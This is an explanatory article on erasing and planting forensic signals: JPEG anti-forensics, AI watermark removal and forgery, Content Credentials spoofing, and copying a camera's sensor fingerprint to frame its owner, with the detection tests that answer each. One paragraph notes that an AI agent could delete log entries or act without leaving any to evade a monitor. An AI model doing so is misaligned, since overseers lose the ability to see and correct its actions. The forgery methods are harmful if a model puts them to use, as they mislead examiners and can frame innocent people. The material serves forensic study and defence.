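# Erased and Planted Detection Signals in Image Forensics, AI Watermarking and Agent Monitoring

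## What does it mean to erase or plant a detection signal?

A detection signal is a measurable property of a file or record that an examiner uses to infer where it came from or what happened to it afterwards. Examples include the faint noise that a camera's sensor leaves in a photograph, a watermark hidden in an AI-generated picture, a signed statement in a file's metadata, and an entry in a log. Someone who wants to mislead the examiner can erase a signal, by removing or weakening it until the detector misses it, or plant one on material that should not carry it. Researchers in image forensics, the study of digital images as evidence, have worked on both attacks since the 2000s. Watermarking researchers usually call planting "forgery" or "spoofing".

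Suppose a camera takes a photograph of a police officer hitting a man at a demonstration and attaches a signed record of the date and device. An AI generator makes an image of a similar scene that never took place and hides a watermark in it. If someone erases the camera's record, the photograph's origin becomes unknown. If someone plants an AI watermark in the photograph, the officer can call it a fake and cite a detector's reading. Someone who wants people to believe the AI-made image could erase its watermark, so that it may pass for an ordinary photograph, or attach a camera's record, which would make it look better documented than most real photographs.

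The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) calls such inversions "reversal" attacks and describes one in each direction. To discredit a real photograph, the attacker opens it in a generative AI tool and uses the "fill" or "erase" function to make an edit too small to matter. The tool works as designed, signing the file as AI-modified and adding a watermark, so the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. A checking site that reads only the watermark will then label the picture as AI-generated or modified. Laundering an AI image is plainly harder. The attacker strips its watermark and signed record, takes a screen capture, and signs the capture with a certificate stolen from a device, adding a statement that a camera captured the scene.

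### The kinds of signal

Some signals are unavoidable by-products, which forensic examiners call traces. *Digital image forensics* (Redi, Taktak and Dugelay, 2010) describes how they arise in a camera. The lens slightly distorts straight lines. A mosaic of coloured filters lets each point on the sensor record only one colour, and software fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. More software adjusts the brightness and colour balance and usually compresses the result as a JPEG. Manufacturers carry out these steps differently, so the resulting regularities can indicate a camera's make or model. To tell apart two cameras of the same model, examiners in 2010 had to rely on flaws in the sensor, above all the camera fingerprint or PRNU (photo-response non-uniformity), a fixed pattern of small differences in light sensitivity between pixels that is present in every photo the sensor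 takes. AI generators also leave traces, and *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025), a review, describes methods that compute a fingerprint for each generator and attribute a picture by correlating its noise with each fingerprint. *SPRINT* (2025) cites recent evidence that attackers can remove or forge these fingerprints when the attribution method is public.

A watermark is a signal added on purpose. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes it by its location in the pixels or words themselves rather than in a separate field. An embedder writes the mark and a matching detector reads it. Google's embedder works on the finished picture, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has marked over ten billion images and video frames. Other schemes write the mark during generation,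 for instance into the initial latent, the random starting noise from which a diffusion model (the usual kind of image generator) makes a picture. A watermark may show only that it is present, or it may carry a payload such as a user's number. Most designers want it to be robust, so that it survives cropping and compression. A fragile watermark is meant to break at the first change, so an attacker must edit the picture and still leave an intact mark.

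Signed metadata is stored alongside the content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are publicly called Content Credentials. The signer's software gathers statements about the file's origin and edits into a manifest, adds a hash (a short number computed from the file, which changes if the file does) and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can then check whether the statements or the pixels have changed since. Signing does not prevent removal. A screenshot does not copy the manifest, and some social media sites delete it at upload. A valid signature also does not make the statements true, so a reader who relies on them has to trust the signer.

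When an AI agent (a program in which a model carries out tasks on its own) runs commands or sends messages, the system around it can log each action. A monitor, often another model, reads the log or watches the actions directly and flags some of them. An agent or an intruder can erase a signal by deleting a log entry or by acting in a way that leaves no revealing entry, and can plant one by adding an entry that blames someone else. Unlike an image examiner, who receives a file from a stranger, the operator of an agent often controls the machine that writes the log.

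### Who gains

Whether an attacker wants to erase or plant a signal depends on what people conclude from it. NIST notes that the same recording methods can be used to show that an AI tool made something or that a camera did. An AI mark is a signal whose presence is meant to show that content was made or edited with AI. An authenticity mark is meant to show that content came from a named camera, person or organisation. Generators' watermarks are normally AI marks, and Content Credentials can be either.

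| | Erased | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| **AI mark** | The maker of a fake, who can pass an AI image off as a photograph | Anyone whom an authentic photograph embarrasses and who wants to dismiss it; anyone who wants to pin a harmful image on a particular AI company or user |
| **Authenticity mark** | Anyone who wants a genuine picture to look unproven; a source who needs to stay anonymous | The maker of a fake, who gets it accepted as the work of a camera or a newsroom |

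A planted mark can discredit real content by labelling it as AI-generated, or help fake content pass as real by labelling it as authentic, so knowing that someone can forge a watermark is not enough to know who should worry. The anonymous source in the table comes from *Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012), a survey of attacks on image forensics that lists protecting whistle-blowers among the legitimate reasons for erasing traces.

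The cells also differ in how much damage the attack does. Erasing an authenticity mark does limited damage at present because most files never had one, so people don't find its absence suspicious. Young and colleagues expect that people may grow sceptical of pictures without signed records as such records spread. If so, stripping a record will become a little more useful with each camera maker that adopts the standard. A planted mark doesn't depend on this change because it supplies positive evidence immediately.

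A person who wants to dismiss a genuine recording may not need to plant anything. Once the public knows that video can be faked, that person can call the recording a deepfake, and the denial works better as public awareness grows. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named this advantage the liar's dividend, though the article mostly concerns the opposite harm, in which fabricated video persuades people that something happened. The accused could also produce altered footage that contradicts the accusation, which *Deep Fakes* considers risky because someone may expose the alteration. Planting an AI mark falls between these two options, because the liar doesn't have to fabricate a scene but has more to show than a bare denial. Experiments can measure how far audiences accept such denials.

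### Forensics as a decision

Böhme and Kirchner treat forensics as a decision between hypotheses. A device captures a scene, software may then process the result, and the examiner sees only the image that comes out at the end. She has to assign it to a class, for example C0 for original images and C1 for processed ones. With two classes the best rule compares likelihoods and decides for processing when

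P(I | C1) / P(I | C0) > τ

where I is the image and τ a threshold. The left side is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this image is under one explanation than under the other. An attack succeeds if it turns the image into another with the same meaning which the examiner's rule puts in a different class, and if the attacker can find that image with a feasible amount of computing.

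Erasing a camera's traces means changing a picture so that it falls into any class other than that camera's. Planting a source means moving the picture into one chosen class, which generally requires both removing the original camera's traces and adding those of the chosen camera. If a counterfeiter only adds camera B's noise pattern to a photograph from camera A, A's pattern remains, somewhat distorted, and an examiner who tests for A may find it.

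Böhme and Kirchner also define a perfect attack as one whose images follow exactly the same probability distribution as genuine members of the target class, so that no analysis of the image could separate them. They measure how far an attack is from this ideal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero for a perfect attack. Nobody can calculate it for real photographs, because nobody knows the distributions. The examiner and the attacker both work from simplified models of what images look like, and whoever has the better model has the advantage.

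A detector makes a false positive when it flags an item that carries no genuine signal, and a false negative when it misses one that does. Designers usually fix the false positive rate first, the share of items without a genuine signal that the detector flags when nobody is attacking. When Gowal and colleagues compared watermarks, they set it at 0.1 percent, or about a thousand wrongly flagged pictures in every million unmarked ones. Attackers cause the same errors deliberately. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) describes erasing and planting a watermark as the same search with opposite targets. The detector D outputs 1 for "marked" and 0 for "unmarked". To erase a watermark, the attacker starts from a watermarked image I_w and looks for a change δ such that D(I_w + δ) = 0. To plant one, the attacker starts from an unmarked image I_b and looks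 for a δ such that D(I_b + δ) = 1. In both cases, the result must look almost the same as the starting image. The false positive rate does not measure how hard it is to find δ, even when the rate is low.

Böhme and Kirchner separate robustness from security to capture this difference between accident and intent. Robustness is a method's reliability under legitimate processing, and security is its reliability when someone is deliberately trying to defeat it. What counts as legitimate depends on the case. A judge ruling on a traffic accident may accept compressed JPEG photographs because someone emailed them to the insurance company, but if a party claims to be handing over the original raw files, the same signs of compression are grounds for suspicion. At the time of their survey, most authors tested new methods by lowering the JPEG quality and recording how far performance fell. This indicates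 average reliability, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Gowal and colleagues make the same distinction for watermarks by testing everyday changes, such as rotations and photo filters, separately from malicious attacks. They consider perfect security against malicious attacks impossible, so they aim to make those attacks require a lot of resources.

Attacks also differ in how many detectors they work against. A targeted attack exploits a weakness in one detector, usually one the attacker knows, and a different detector may well catch the result. A universal attack is designed to keep as many statistical properties of the image as possible looking normal, so that it also works against detectors the attacker has never seen. Combining all the known targeted attacks does not produce a universal one, because they interfere with each other. Heavy but plausible compression is an easier substitute.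 It removes many subtle traces at once, but nobody can then present the picture as an untouched original.

The remaining distinction is when the attack happens. A post-processing attack alters a finished image, while an integrated attack changes the capture or editing process so that the trace never forms. Böhme and Kirchner mention firmware that let owners run almost any image-processing routine inside most Canon cameras of the period. With it, an owner could suppress the camera's traces before an image left the device.

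### What an attacker may have

Claims about security mean little until one knows what the attacker had to work with. Four resources recur in the literature.

- Sample content. The attacker in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* knows neither the generator's weights nor the watermarking algorithm, but may collect marked images and extract what they have in common. Pairs of the same picture with and without the mark help far more, since comparing them exposes what the embedder changed.
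- Access to the detector. An attacker who can submit pictures and read the verdicts can alter an image little by little and learn where the verdict flips, which is known as an oracle attack. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) grades attackers by whether they have one sample, many samples, or many samples and a detector to query, and credits an earlier defence with covering only the first two cases. Young and colleagues advise extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before anyone opens a detector to the public. They also describe a California law, due to apply from August 2026, that obliges AI providers to offer a public detection tool.
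- Access to the embedder. Microsoft's photograph-discrediting attacker has this and needs nothing else. An embedder also lets its user make matched pairs at will, or write a second watermark over the first. In *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) the attacker holds a public embedder and detector but no key, and the evaluation runs removal, disruption and forgery attacks on about 13,000 images.
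- The key. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography: assume that the opponent knows the whole system except the key. Someone who has the key as well can write marks that pass every check of the mark itself. With signed metadata, the remedy is to report the theft so that checking tools stop trusting the stolen certificate.

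Unintended traces have no key. A camera's owner does not choose its fingerprint and cannot replace that fingerprint if it is stolen. A forger can estimate it from photographs published online, without access to the camera. Böhme and Kirchner consider keeping the forensic method secret a poor substitute for a key, because independent experts must be able to examine any method that helps to convict someone in open court. *SPRINT* nevertheless tries to add secrecy to the attribution of AI images. The classical detectors of editing traces had no such protection, and attackers could study them in the published papers.

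## How were traces of image editing erased, and what did erasing leave behind?

For about a decade, attackers and examiners published responses to each other's work on JPEG compression. Signs of compression in a supposedly raw original show that somebody has re-saved the file and may have edited it. A region pasted in from another photograph may also have a different compression history from its surroundings. Stamm, Tjoa and colleagues (2010), in *Anti-forensics of JPEG compression*, noted that examiners use this history to find manipulation and locate forged regions, and then showed how to remove its traces.

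### The gaps that compression leaves

A JPEG encoder cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block, with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), into 64 numbers called coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly one wave pattern is present in the block, from its average brightness to its finest detail. The encoder divides every coefficient y by a step q and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by q again:

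stored value = round(y / q)

recovered value = q × stored value

With a step of 10, a coefficient of 23 is stored as 2 and decoded as 20, as is every other coefficient between 15 and 25. A larger step reduces both the file size and the picture quality.

The effect is visible in a histogram of one coefficient's values across all blocks. Böhme and Kirchner plot this for a picture that has never been compressed, and the histogram is smooth, highest at zero and falling on both sides. When they compress the picture at quality 60, which means a step of 10 for the coefficient they chose, the values gather in narrow spikes at 0, ±10, ±20 and so on, with almost nothing in between. The spike at zero is several times taller than the old peak because values from −5 to 5 have been rounded to zero. Each spike is slightly wider at its base because the decoder rounds pixels to whole numbers, which shifts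 the coefficients a little, but not enough to fill the gaps even at a step of 2.

An examiner who receives an uncompressed file can therefore repeat the transform, look for gaps and work out the old step from the distance between spikes. A detector published in 2003 automates this by estimating the most likely step for each coefficient and reporting earlier compression if any estimate exceeds 1. Compression also leaves small jumps in brightness where two blocks meet, and a separate blockiness detector measures these jumps.

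### Filling the gaps with noise

Stamm and colleagues filled the gaps by adding noise. In an uncompressed photograph, the histogram of every coefficient except the one for average brightness roughly follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetric peak with density

f(x) = (λ/2) · exp(−λ|x|)

where λ sets how steeply the peak falls. Compression leaves the heights of the spikes, so an attacker can estimate λ from them. The attacker then moves each coefficient to a random place in the interval that rounding had merged. With a step of 10, a coefficient at 20 goes somewhere between 15 and 25, and more often into the lower half, where the Laplace curve is higher. Average brightness follows no such curve, so the method draws its new values evenly from the interval. The resulting histogram looks much like that of an uncompressed picture. Stamm and Liu (2011), in *Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression*,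 gave the approach a full journal treatment.

The 2010 test used 244 images, compressed at qualities of 90, 70 and 50. After erasing, the step estimator still detected compression in 4, 7 and 18 percent of them, respectively. Böhme and Kirchner criticize the test for not reporting a false positive rate. Fan, Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of estimator on pictures that had never been compressed in *JPEG Anti-forensics Using Non-parametric DCT Quantization Noise Estimation and Natural Image Statistics* (2013). It wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the 1,000 pictures from one collection, UCID, but about 25 percent of the 10,000 in another, BOSSBase, and 61.5 percent in one tenth of BOSSBase. Most of the errors occurred because the estimator chose a step of 3 instead of 1 whenever more than about two thirds of the coefficients were multiples of 3, including zero. The 4 percent still detected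 after erasing may therefore be no more than the estimator would have flagged among pictures that were never compressed. Even without erasing, this estimator alone would have given an examiner weak evidence.

To hide the jumps between blocks, Stamm's group applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and then added a little random noise. With stronger settings, this hid even visible compression from the blockiness detector, but it failed at the extremely low quality of 10.

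### How examiners found the noise

A histogram records how many coefficients have each value, but not where in the picture they are. The noise corrected the counts but put values in the wrong places, because it was added to smooth areas such as clear sky as well as textured areas such as grass.

The noise also never pushed a coefficient out of its interval. If an examiner compresses the picture again with the original step, rounding therefore returns each coefficient to its old spike and removes the noise, whereas a smaller step preserves much of it. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011) based a test on this difference in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics*. The examiner recompresses the picture at a series of quality settings and measures how much neighbouring pixels differ at each one. A jump in noisiness from one setting to the next exposes the erasing and indicates the original quality.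 The test detected 97 percent of the pictures whose traces had been erased. A 2013 paper by the same researchers, *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics*, reported an average accuracy of 93 percent, which rose above 99 percent when nearly lossless compression was excluded. Such compression uses very small steps, so it leaves few traces and erasing them adds little noise.

In *Countering Counter-Forensics*, Lai and Böhme (2011) worked on both detecting and improving the eraser, using two sets of 800 greyscale pictures. The estimate of λ sometimes has no solution, as when a coefficient has been rounded to zero in every block and no spread remains to measure. They built a detector for this flaw, then repaired the eraser by filling in the missing estimates, and the repaired version escaped their detector. They caught it with a different test, adapted from steganalysis, the search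 for messages hidden in files. The examiner crops the picture by four pixels in each direction, so that the 8 × 8 grid falls in new places, and compares how much the fine-detail coefficients vary before and after. Cropping makes little difference to an uncompressed photograph, but it changes the variation in an erased one because the noise still follows the old grid.

Singh and Singh (2019) counted how often each pair of values occurs side by side, a second-order statistic, to detect the grainy noise that a plain histogram misses.

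### Attackers who knew the new tests

The eraser that examiners had caught so far was designed before their tests existed. Fan and colleagues later designed another, already knowing about both the recompression test and the crop test.

Their method first restores the compressed picture by searching for the most probable version, given how small patches of ordinary photographs look in 338 separate images. It then shifts the restored picture by a pixel, compresses it again at the same quality and records the rounding errors. To fill the gaps, it adds noise based on these errors instead of assuming a Laplace curve. A final optimisation smooths the picture while keeping down the quantities that the two tests measure. The detector scores below are for 1,000 UCID pictures compressed at random qualities between 30 and 90. A score of 1 means that a detector separated the pictures perfectly from uncompressed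 ones, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

| Pictures tested | Blockiness detector | Recompression test (Valenzise and colleagues) | Crop test (Lai and Böhme) | Image quality (PSNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, nothing erased | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 35.2 dB |
| Gaps filled with noise | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 31.5 dB |
| Gaps filled, then median filter | −0.21 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 30.1 dB |
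| Eraser by Fan and colleagues | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 34.3 dB |

The step estimator flagged 0.5 percent of the pictures from the new eraser, compared with 1.6 percent of untouched pictures. So the tests that had almost always detected the original noise became nearly useless once an attacker took them into account. The older combination of noise and median filter had already lowered the crop test's result to 0.19, although its designers published it before that test existed.

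The last column shows how much each method degraded the picture, measured as a drop in PSNR. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares a picture with its uncompressed original on a logarithmic scale, and a drop of 3 dB means that the squared error has doubled. Random filling should cause a drop of about that size. If the true values are spread evenly across an interval of width q, rounding alone causes a mean squared error of q²/12, and moving each coefficient to an independent random place in the interval adds the same amount again. The measured drop was 3.7 dB, and the median filter raised it to 5.1 dB. The eraser by Fan and colleagues lowered PSNR by 0.9 dB, which is about a quarter more squared error than the JPEG already had, so examiners could no longer count on good concealment to badly degrade the picture.

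Fan and colleagues also tried six detectors similar to the crop test, which averaged −0.13. This is weak evidence about how other kinds of detector would perform, because the optimisation already covers crops of up to seven pixels. *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* describes a later eraser that also defeated existing detectors of both compression and erasing, and that could disguise double compression.

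### Resizing, contrast and the median filter

Researchers who erased other editing traces had similar exchanges with those who detected them. When software resizes or rotates a picture, it computes new pixels as weighted averages of old ones, and the weights repeat at regular intervals. If an examiner predicts each pixel from its neighbours, the prediction errors repeat too, and appear as peaks in a frequency spectrum. In 2008 Kirchner and Böhme broke up the repetition by splitting the picture into coarse content and fine detail. They resized the detail while shifting each pixel by a small random amount, with smaller shifts near edges to keep them from looking jagged. They then resized the coarse content, applied a median filter to it, and added the two parts together.

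They tested this on up to 200 images, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detector still flagged 10 to 20 percent of the pictures whose traces had been erased, which Böhme and Kirchner call a residual risk for the counterfeiter. This time they measured PSNR against the same picture resized in the ordinary way, and it was between 30 and 40 dB for scaling and about 40 dB for rotation. They also suspected that the method left new traces, and knew of no research on how detectable these were.

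Examiners already had detectors for the median filter, which attackers can use to hide resizing. An attacker can disguise the filter too, by restoring the usual distribution of differences between neighbouring pixels. *Countering anti-forensics of median filtering* uses the traces of that disguise to detect it, so the attacker may have to hide those traces as well. *Median Filtered Image Quality Enhancement and Anti-Forensics via Variational Deconvolution* offers another disguise, which also improves the filtered picture.

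Contrast adjustment leaves gaps and peaks in the histogram of pixel brightness, because software stretches whole-number values and rounds them again. Adding slight noise removes these traces and changes the picture little. In one experiment that Böhme and Kirchner report, a detector that had caught every adjusted picture caught none of those with erased traces at a false positive rate of 5 percent, and the PSNR relative to ordinary adjustment was about 47.5 dB. Here too, examiners turned to second-order statistics, which describe pairs of pixels. Ravi, Subramanyam and Emmanuel responded in *ACE* with a method that adjusts contrast without much disturbing either the histogram or the pair statistics.

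### Learned erasers

Someone designing an eraser by hand must know which statistics to repair, but a neural network can learn the repair from examples. One early design used a generative adversarial network, in which a detector learns to tell erased pictures from uncompressed ones while an eraser learns to defeat it. *End-to-End Anti-Forensics Network of Single and Double JPEG Detection* (Kim, Ahn and Lee, 2021) reports that this design gave better-looking pictures but did not hide the compression well, and that its designers tested it against only one detector.

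Kim and colleagues trained their network without pitting it against a detector. They gave it compressed pictures and penalised three kinds of error: differences from the uncompressed original, differences between the two DCT histograms, and the kind of roughness that appears at block edges. They trained it on 64,000 pieces of greyscale photographs, each 256 × 256 pixels, and tested it on 12,000 others. For pictures compressed at quality 60, six detectors did little better than guessing, including the recompression test and the crop test. The comparison favoured the examiner, because Kim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to best separate these same erased and uncompressed pictures.

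Kim and colleagues write that their method uses no prior knowledge of the detectors it faces. This is only partly right, because its histogram penalty compares variances in the same way as Lai and Böhme's crop test. The strongest earlier eraser, from *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality*, fooled the six detectors slightly better on average, but it was slow and left the pictures noisier, while Kim and colleagues' method left them slightly blurred. They also tried a network that other researchers had trained only to make JPEGs look better. It raised the image quality but left the gaps in the histogram, and most of the detectors still flagged its pictures.

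A forger often has to save the finished picture as a JPEG again, so the eraser must also hide the fact that the picture has been compressed twice. Kim and colleagues recompressed the erased pictures at qualities of 75, 85 and 95 and tested them on two neural networks, one that uses DCT histograms and one that uses pixels. The earlier eraser did well against the histogram network and worse against the pixel network. It did particularly badly when a crop between the two compressions had shifted the block grid, especially if the second compression was strong. The learned eraser did better in nearly all these cases. At quality 95, the networks labelled most of its pictures as compressed only once, but the scores still differed from those of pictures that had been compressed only once, so an examiner could have caught many of them by moving the threshold.

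Kim and colleagues trained both networks on ordinary pictures that had been compressed once or twice, never on erased ones. An examiner who obtains the eraser can run it on thousands of photographs and train a detector on the output, the same advantage Fan and colleagues had as attackers. Kim and colleagues did not run that experiment, so their results only show how well the eraser works against examiners who have not yet seen it.

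### Does erasing always leave a trace?

In *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics* (2011), Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro concluded that erasing methods are "bound to leave characteristic traces". They had found that even a version of the noise tuned to be less visible failed to conceal the compression completely. Their conclusion fits the record well for the erasing methods of 2011, but it is hard to test as a general law, because nobody can compute whether an attack is perfect in Böhme and Kirchner's sense, and a sceptic can always say that the right detector hasn't been invented. An examiner needs a trace that an available test can find and that rarely appears in pictures that haven't been tampered with.

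Erasing the traces of editing sometimes makes a picture look more authentic than a real photograph. Editing disturbs the pattern that a camera's software leaves when it fills in missing colours, so a counterfeiter may want to restore that pattern. In an experiment on 1,000 pictures that Böhme and Kirchner describe, every restored picture passed as authentic, but the scores were on the whole higher than those of real photographs. They think this is because cameras process a picture further after filling in the colours, which weakens the pattern. The median filter had a similar effect in the JPEG test. Its score of −0.21 means that the blockiness detector tended to rate erased pictures as less blocky than genuine ones, so unusual smoothness could have given an examiner some evidence of erasure.

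The narrower claim failed against the better-informed erasers, at least with the detectors of the time. It also fails against heavy compression, which leaves an obvious trace, but one so common in honest people's pictures that the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Newer kinds of compression may unintentionally help forgers further. Berthet (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods and Advancements in Digital Image Forensics*, tested AI-based compression on two tasks that depend on compression traces, detecting forgeries and recognising which social network a picture had passed through. This compression lowered performance more than other manipulations that reduced image quality by the same amount. If such formats become common, their traces will be as weak as evidence of forgery as JPEG traces are now. Attackers can also repair the damage that cruder methods do. *Deep Image Restoration For Image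 Anti-Forensics* (2024) uses restoration networks to do this after blurring, noise or JPEG compression.

Larger pictures give an examiner more evidence of erasure, because small differences in each block add up. If the blocks were independent, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between erased and genuine pictures would grow in proportion to the number of blocks. A piece of 256 × 256 pixels has 1,024 blocks, while a twelve-megapixel photograph has nearly 190,000. Kim and colleagues expected erasure to be easier to detect in larger pictures, but found about the same level of concealment at 512 × 512 pixels. That is only about a fiftieth of a twelve-megapixel photograph, so their result does not show that erasure would escape detection in the full-size file. A forger could still avoid a full-size test by publishing only a small copy, if that would be plausible.

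Lai and Böhme, Fan and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all tested greyscale pictures or the brightness channel alone, so their results don't show whether the colour channels would have revealed the erasing. The "forgeries" in the tests by Fan and Kim were whole authentic photographs that the researchers had compressed and then cleaned, with no inserted person and no seam to hide. A real counterfeiter may have to resize the inserted figure, match its contrast and conceal the compression of two source pictures, and removing one trace may disturb the repair of another.

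## How can a camera's fingerprint be planted, and how can the victim show it?

A planted camera fingerprint ties a picture to someone, whereas erasing the traces of editing only makes a doctored picture harder to challenge. Examiners treat a fingerprint match as evidence that a particular device took a photo. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) singles out one use of such matches, finding the source of child abuse images. Someone who can plant a fingerprint can therefore make an innocent camera owner look like the maker of a criminal picture.

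### Matching a photo to a camera

The usual model of a photo I is

I = I0 + I0 · K + noise

where I0 is the picture that a perfect sensor would have recorded and K, the fingerprint, gives each pixel's slight excess or lack of sensitivity as a small positive or negative number. Because K multiplies the light, a pixel with K = 0.01 turns a brightness of 200 into 202, but a brightness of 10 into only 10.1. Dark areas therefore show almost no fingerprint. Overexposed areas show none, since all their pixels have reached the maximum value.

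To estimate K, an examiner runs a photo through a denoising filter and keeps what the filter removed, the noise residual W. This contains the fingerprint, random noise and some details of the scene that the filter mistook for noise. The random noise and the scene change from photo to photo while the fingerprint stays the same, so averaging over many photos brings it out. The standard estimate from N photos is

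K̂ = (W1·I1 + … + WN·IN) / (I1² + … + IN²)

calculated separately for each pixel. It gives more weight to bright photos, where the fingerprint is stronger. Evenly lit photos of a clear sky or a white wall work best because they contain little else for the filter to confuse with noise.

The examiner then takes the residual of the questioned picture J and measures how well it correlates with the fingerprint expected at J's brightness:

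ρ = corr(W_J, J · K̂)

A perfect match would give a correlation of 1, but random noise makes up most of any residual, so real matches score far lower. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, needed a threshold of only 0.0046 to keep false matches to one in a thousand. Their pictures measured 1024 × 1024 pixels, or about a million pixels each. If those pixels were independent, chance correlations would typically be about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.005 is unlikely to be chance. Many examiners now use a related score, the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), which compares the correlation at the best alignment of picture and fingerprint with the background level at other alignments. They usually count a PCE above 60 as a match.

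### Copying the fingerprint

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, describe an attack by Eve, who wants to frame a camera owner called Alice. Eve collects N photos that Alice has posted online and estimates the fingerprint from them, just as an examiner would. She then plants her estimate K̂_E in a picture J from a different camera:

J′ = J · (1 + α · K̂_E)

where α sets the strength and software rounds the result to whole pixel values. Goljan and colleagues point out that the fingerprint behaves like a watermark, and that attackers had already copied watermarks from one image to another in much the same way.

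The strength, α, is hard to choose. If it is too small, the picture won't match Alice's camera, and if it is too large, the match will be suspiciously good. Eve can set α by comparing her forgery with one of Alice's photos of a similar scene, but Li and colleagues object that doing this properly requires the true fingerprint, which she doesn't have. They instead chose α to produce a fixed loss of picture quality.

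Other traces in J can also reveal the forgery. Its JPEG settings may not be ones that Alice's camera uses, and recompressing it with the right settings can leave signs of double compression. The camera that took J may also have filled in missing colours differently from Alice's. Eve can avoid many of these problems by taking J with a camera of the same model as Alice's. That camera leaves its own fingerprint, which Goljan and colleagues consider hard to suppress, but she may not need to suppress it if no examiner can ever get hold of the camera, and in their scenario she destroys it.

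The changes are invisible. Goljan and colleagues measured a PSNR of 51 to 53 dB between the forged picture and the original. The best JPEG eraser reached about 34 dB against its uncompressed originals. When Li and colleagues planted fingerprints at 50 dB in 900 pictures from three cameras, at least 99.67 percent of the pictures from each camera matched Alice's camera. A match alone therefore cannot rule out that someone with access to the owner's photos planted the fingerprint.

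### The triangle test

Alice's defence relies on the imperfection of Eve's estimate. Averaging reduces the noise of the individual photos but doesn't remove it, so what Eve plants is roughly

K̂_E ≈ K + (R1 + … + RN) / N

where R1 is the residue of the first stolen photo, containing its random noise and scraps of its scene, and so on up to RN. The forged picture therefore resembles each stolen photo slightly more than two photos from the same camera should resemble each other.

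To detect the excess, Alice has to know how much resemblance is normal. If two pictures have only the fingerprint in common, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their separate correlations with the fingerprint. If each has a correlation of 0.1 with it, for example, they should have a correlation of about 0.01 with each other. Goljan and colleagues refine this into a prediction for a candidate photo I and the forged picture J′:

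ĉ(I, J′) = corr(W_I, K̂_A) · corr(W_J′, K̂_A) · μ / q²

Here K̂_A is Alice's own estimate of the fingerprint, made from photos that Eve cannot have used, and q, which is at most 1, measures that estimate's quality. The factor μ accounts for the content of the two pictures, which correlate more if both show the fingerprint strongly in the same places and less if one is dark where the other is bright. The test is named after the triangle whose sides are the three correlations, between the two pictures and between each picture and the fingerprint.

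Alice calibrates the prediction on photos that Eve cannot have used. For each one, she plots the measured correlation with J′ against the predicted correlation. She then fits a straight line and records how widely the points scatter around it. If another photo lies well above the line, Eve probably used it. Alice learns that the picture is a forgery and which of her photos went into it, which is more persuasive in court than a bare denial. Designers of forgery-evident watermarks try to make planting detectable in a similar way.

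Goljan and colleagues tested this with two Canon cameras. They gave Eve the best estimator in the literature. Eve slightly denoised each target picture to weaken its existing fingerprint, then planted Alice's. They attacked six pictures from Flickr and calibrated the test on 669 of Alice's photos, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates among the six pictures. The last column covers a variant that compares two forgeries.

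| Photos Eve copied from | Stolen photos detected | Second forgeries detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

Stealing more photos helps Eve because each one contributes a smaller share of the average. Goljan and colleagues consider the test quite reliable when she has stolen fewer than about 30 photos, and expect it to perform poorly on single photos when she has stolen more than 200. The lowest detection rates all came from a picture in which overexposed sky filled 27.6 percent of the frame. Tightening the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 hardly changed the detection rates for 20 stolen photos, but lowered those for 100 to between 6 and 61 percent. The quality of Alice's own fingerprint mattered little, and one made from 15 evenly lit photos worked as well as one made from 100.

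These rates apply to each stolen photo separately, so they understate what Alice can show with a large collection. Suppose that Eve used 100 of the 2,000 photos Alice has posted, and that the test catches only 20 percent of them. Alice should find about 20 stolen photos plus two false alarms, whereas an authentic picture should produce only about two hits. Goljan and colleagues pooled the evidence more formally for one of their pictures. Testing photos individually had caught 48 percent of the 100 stolen ones, but combining the results for 40 photos, about half of them stolen, detected the forgery about 99 percent of the time, or 82 percent at the stricter false alarm rate.

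### What Alice needs to have

The main limit is that Alice must have the stolen photos. If Eve borrowed the camera, took her own pictures with it and deleted them, Alice has nothing to compare with the forgery. Someone who has posted photos for years may have lost track of some, and may have to test every photo she ever published.

The variant in the table's last column avoids this problem if Eve makes at least two forgeries with the same estimate. The forgeries then share the residue of all the stolen photos, so Alice can compare them with each other without having any of those photos. If both forgeries started as pictures from Eve's camera, they may also share some of its noise. This probably helps explain why Li and colleagues still detected at least 98 percent of ordinary copies with this variant when Eve had stolen 300 photos. Eve can prevent this comparison by making only one forgery,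 or weaken the evidence by using a different camera for each forgery.

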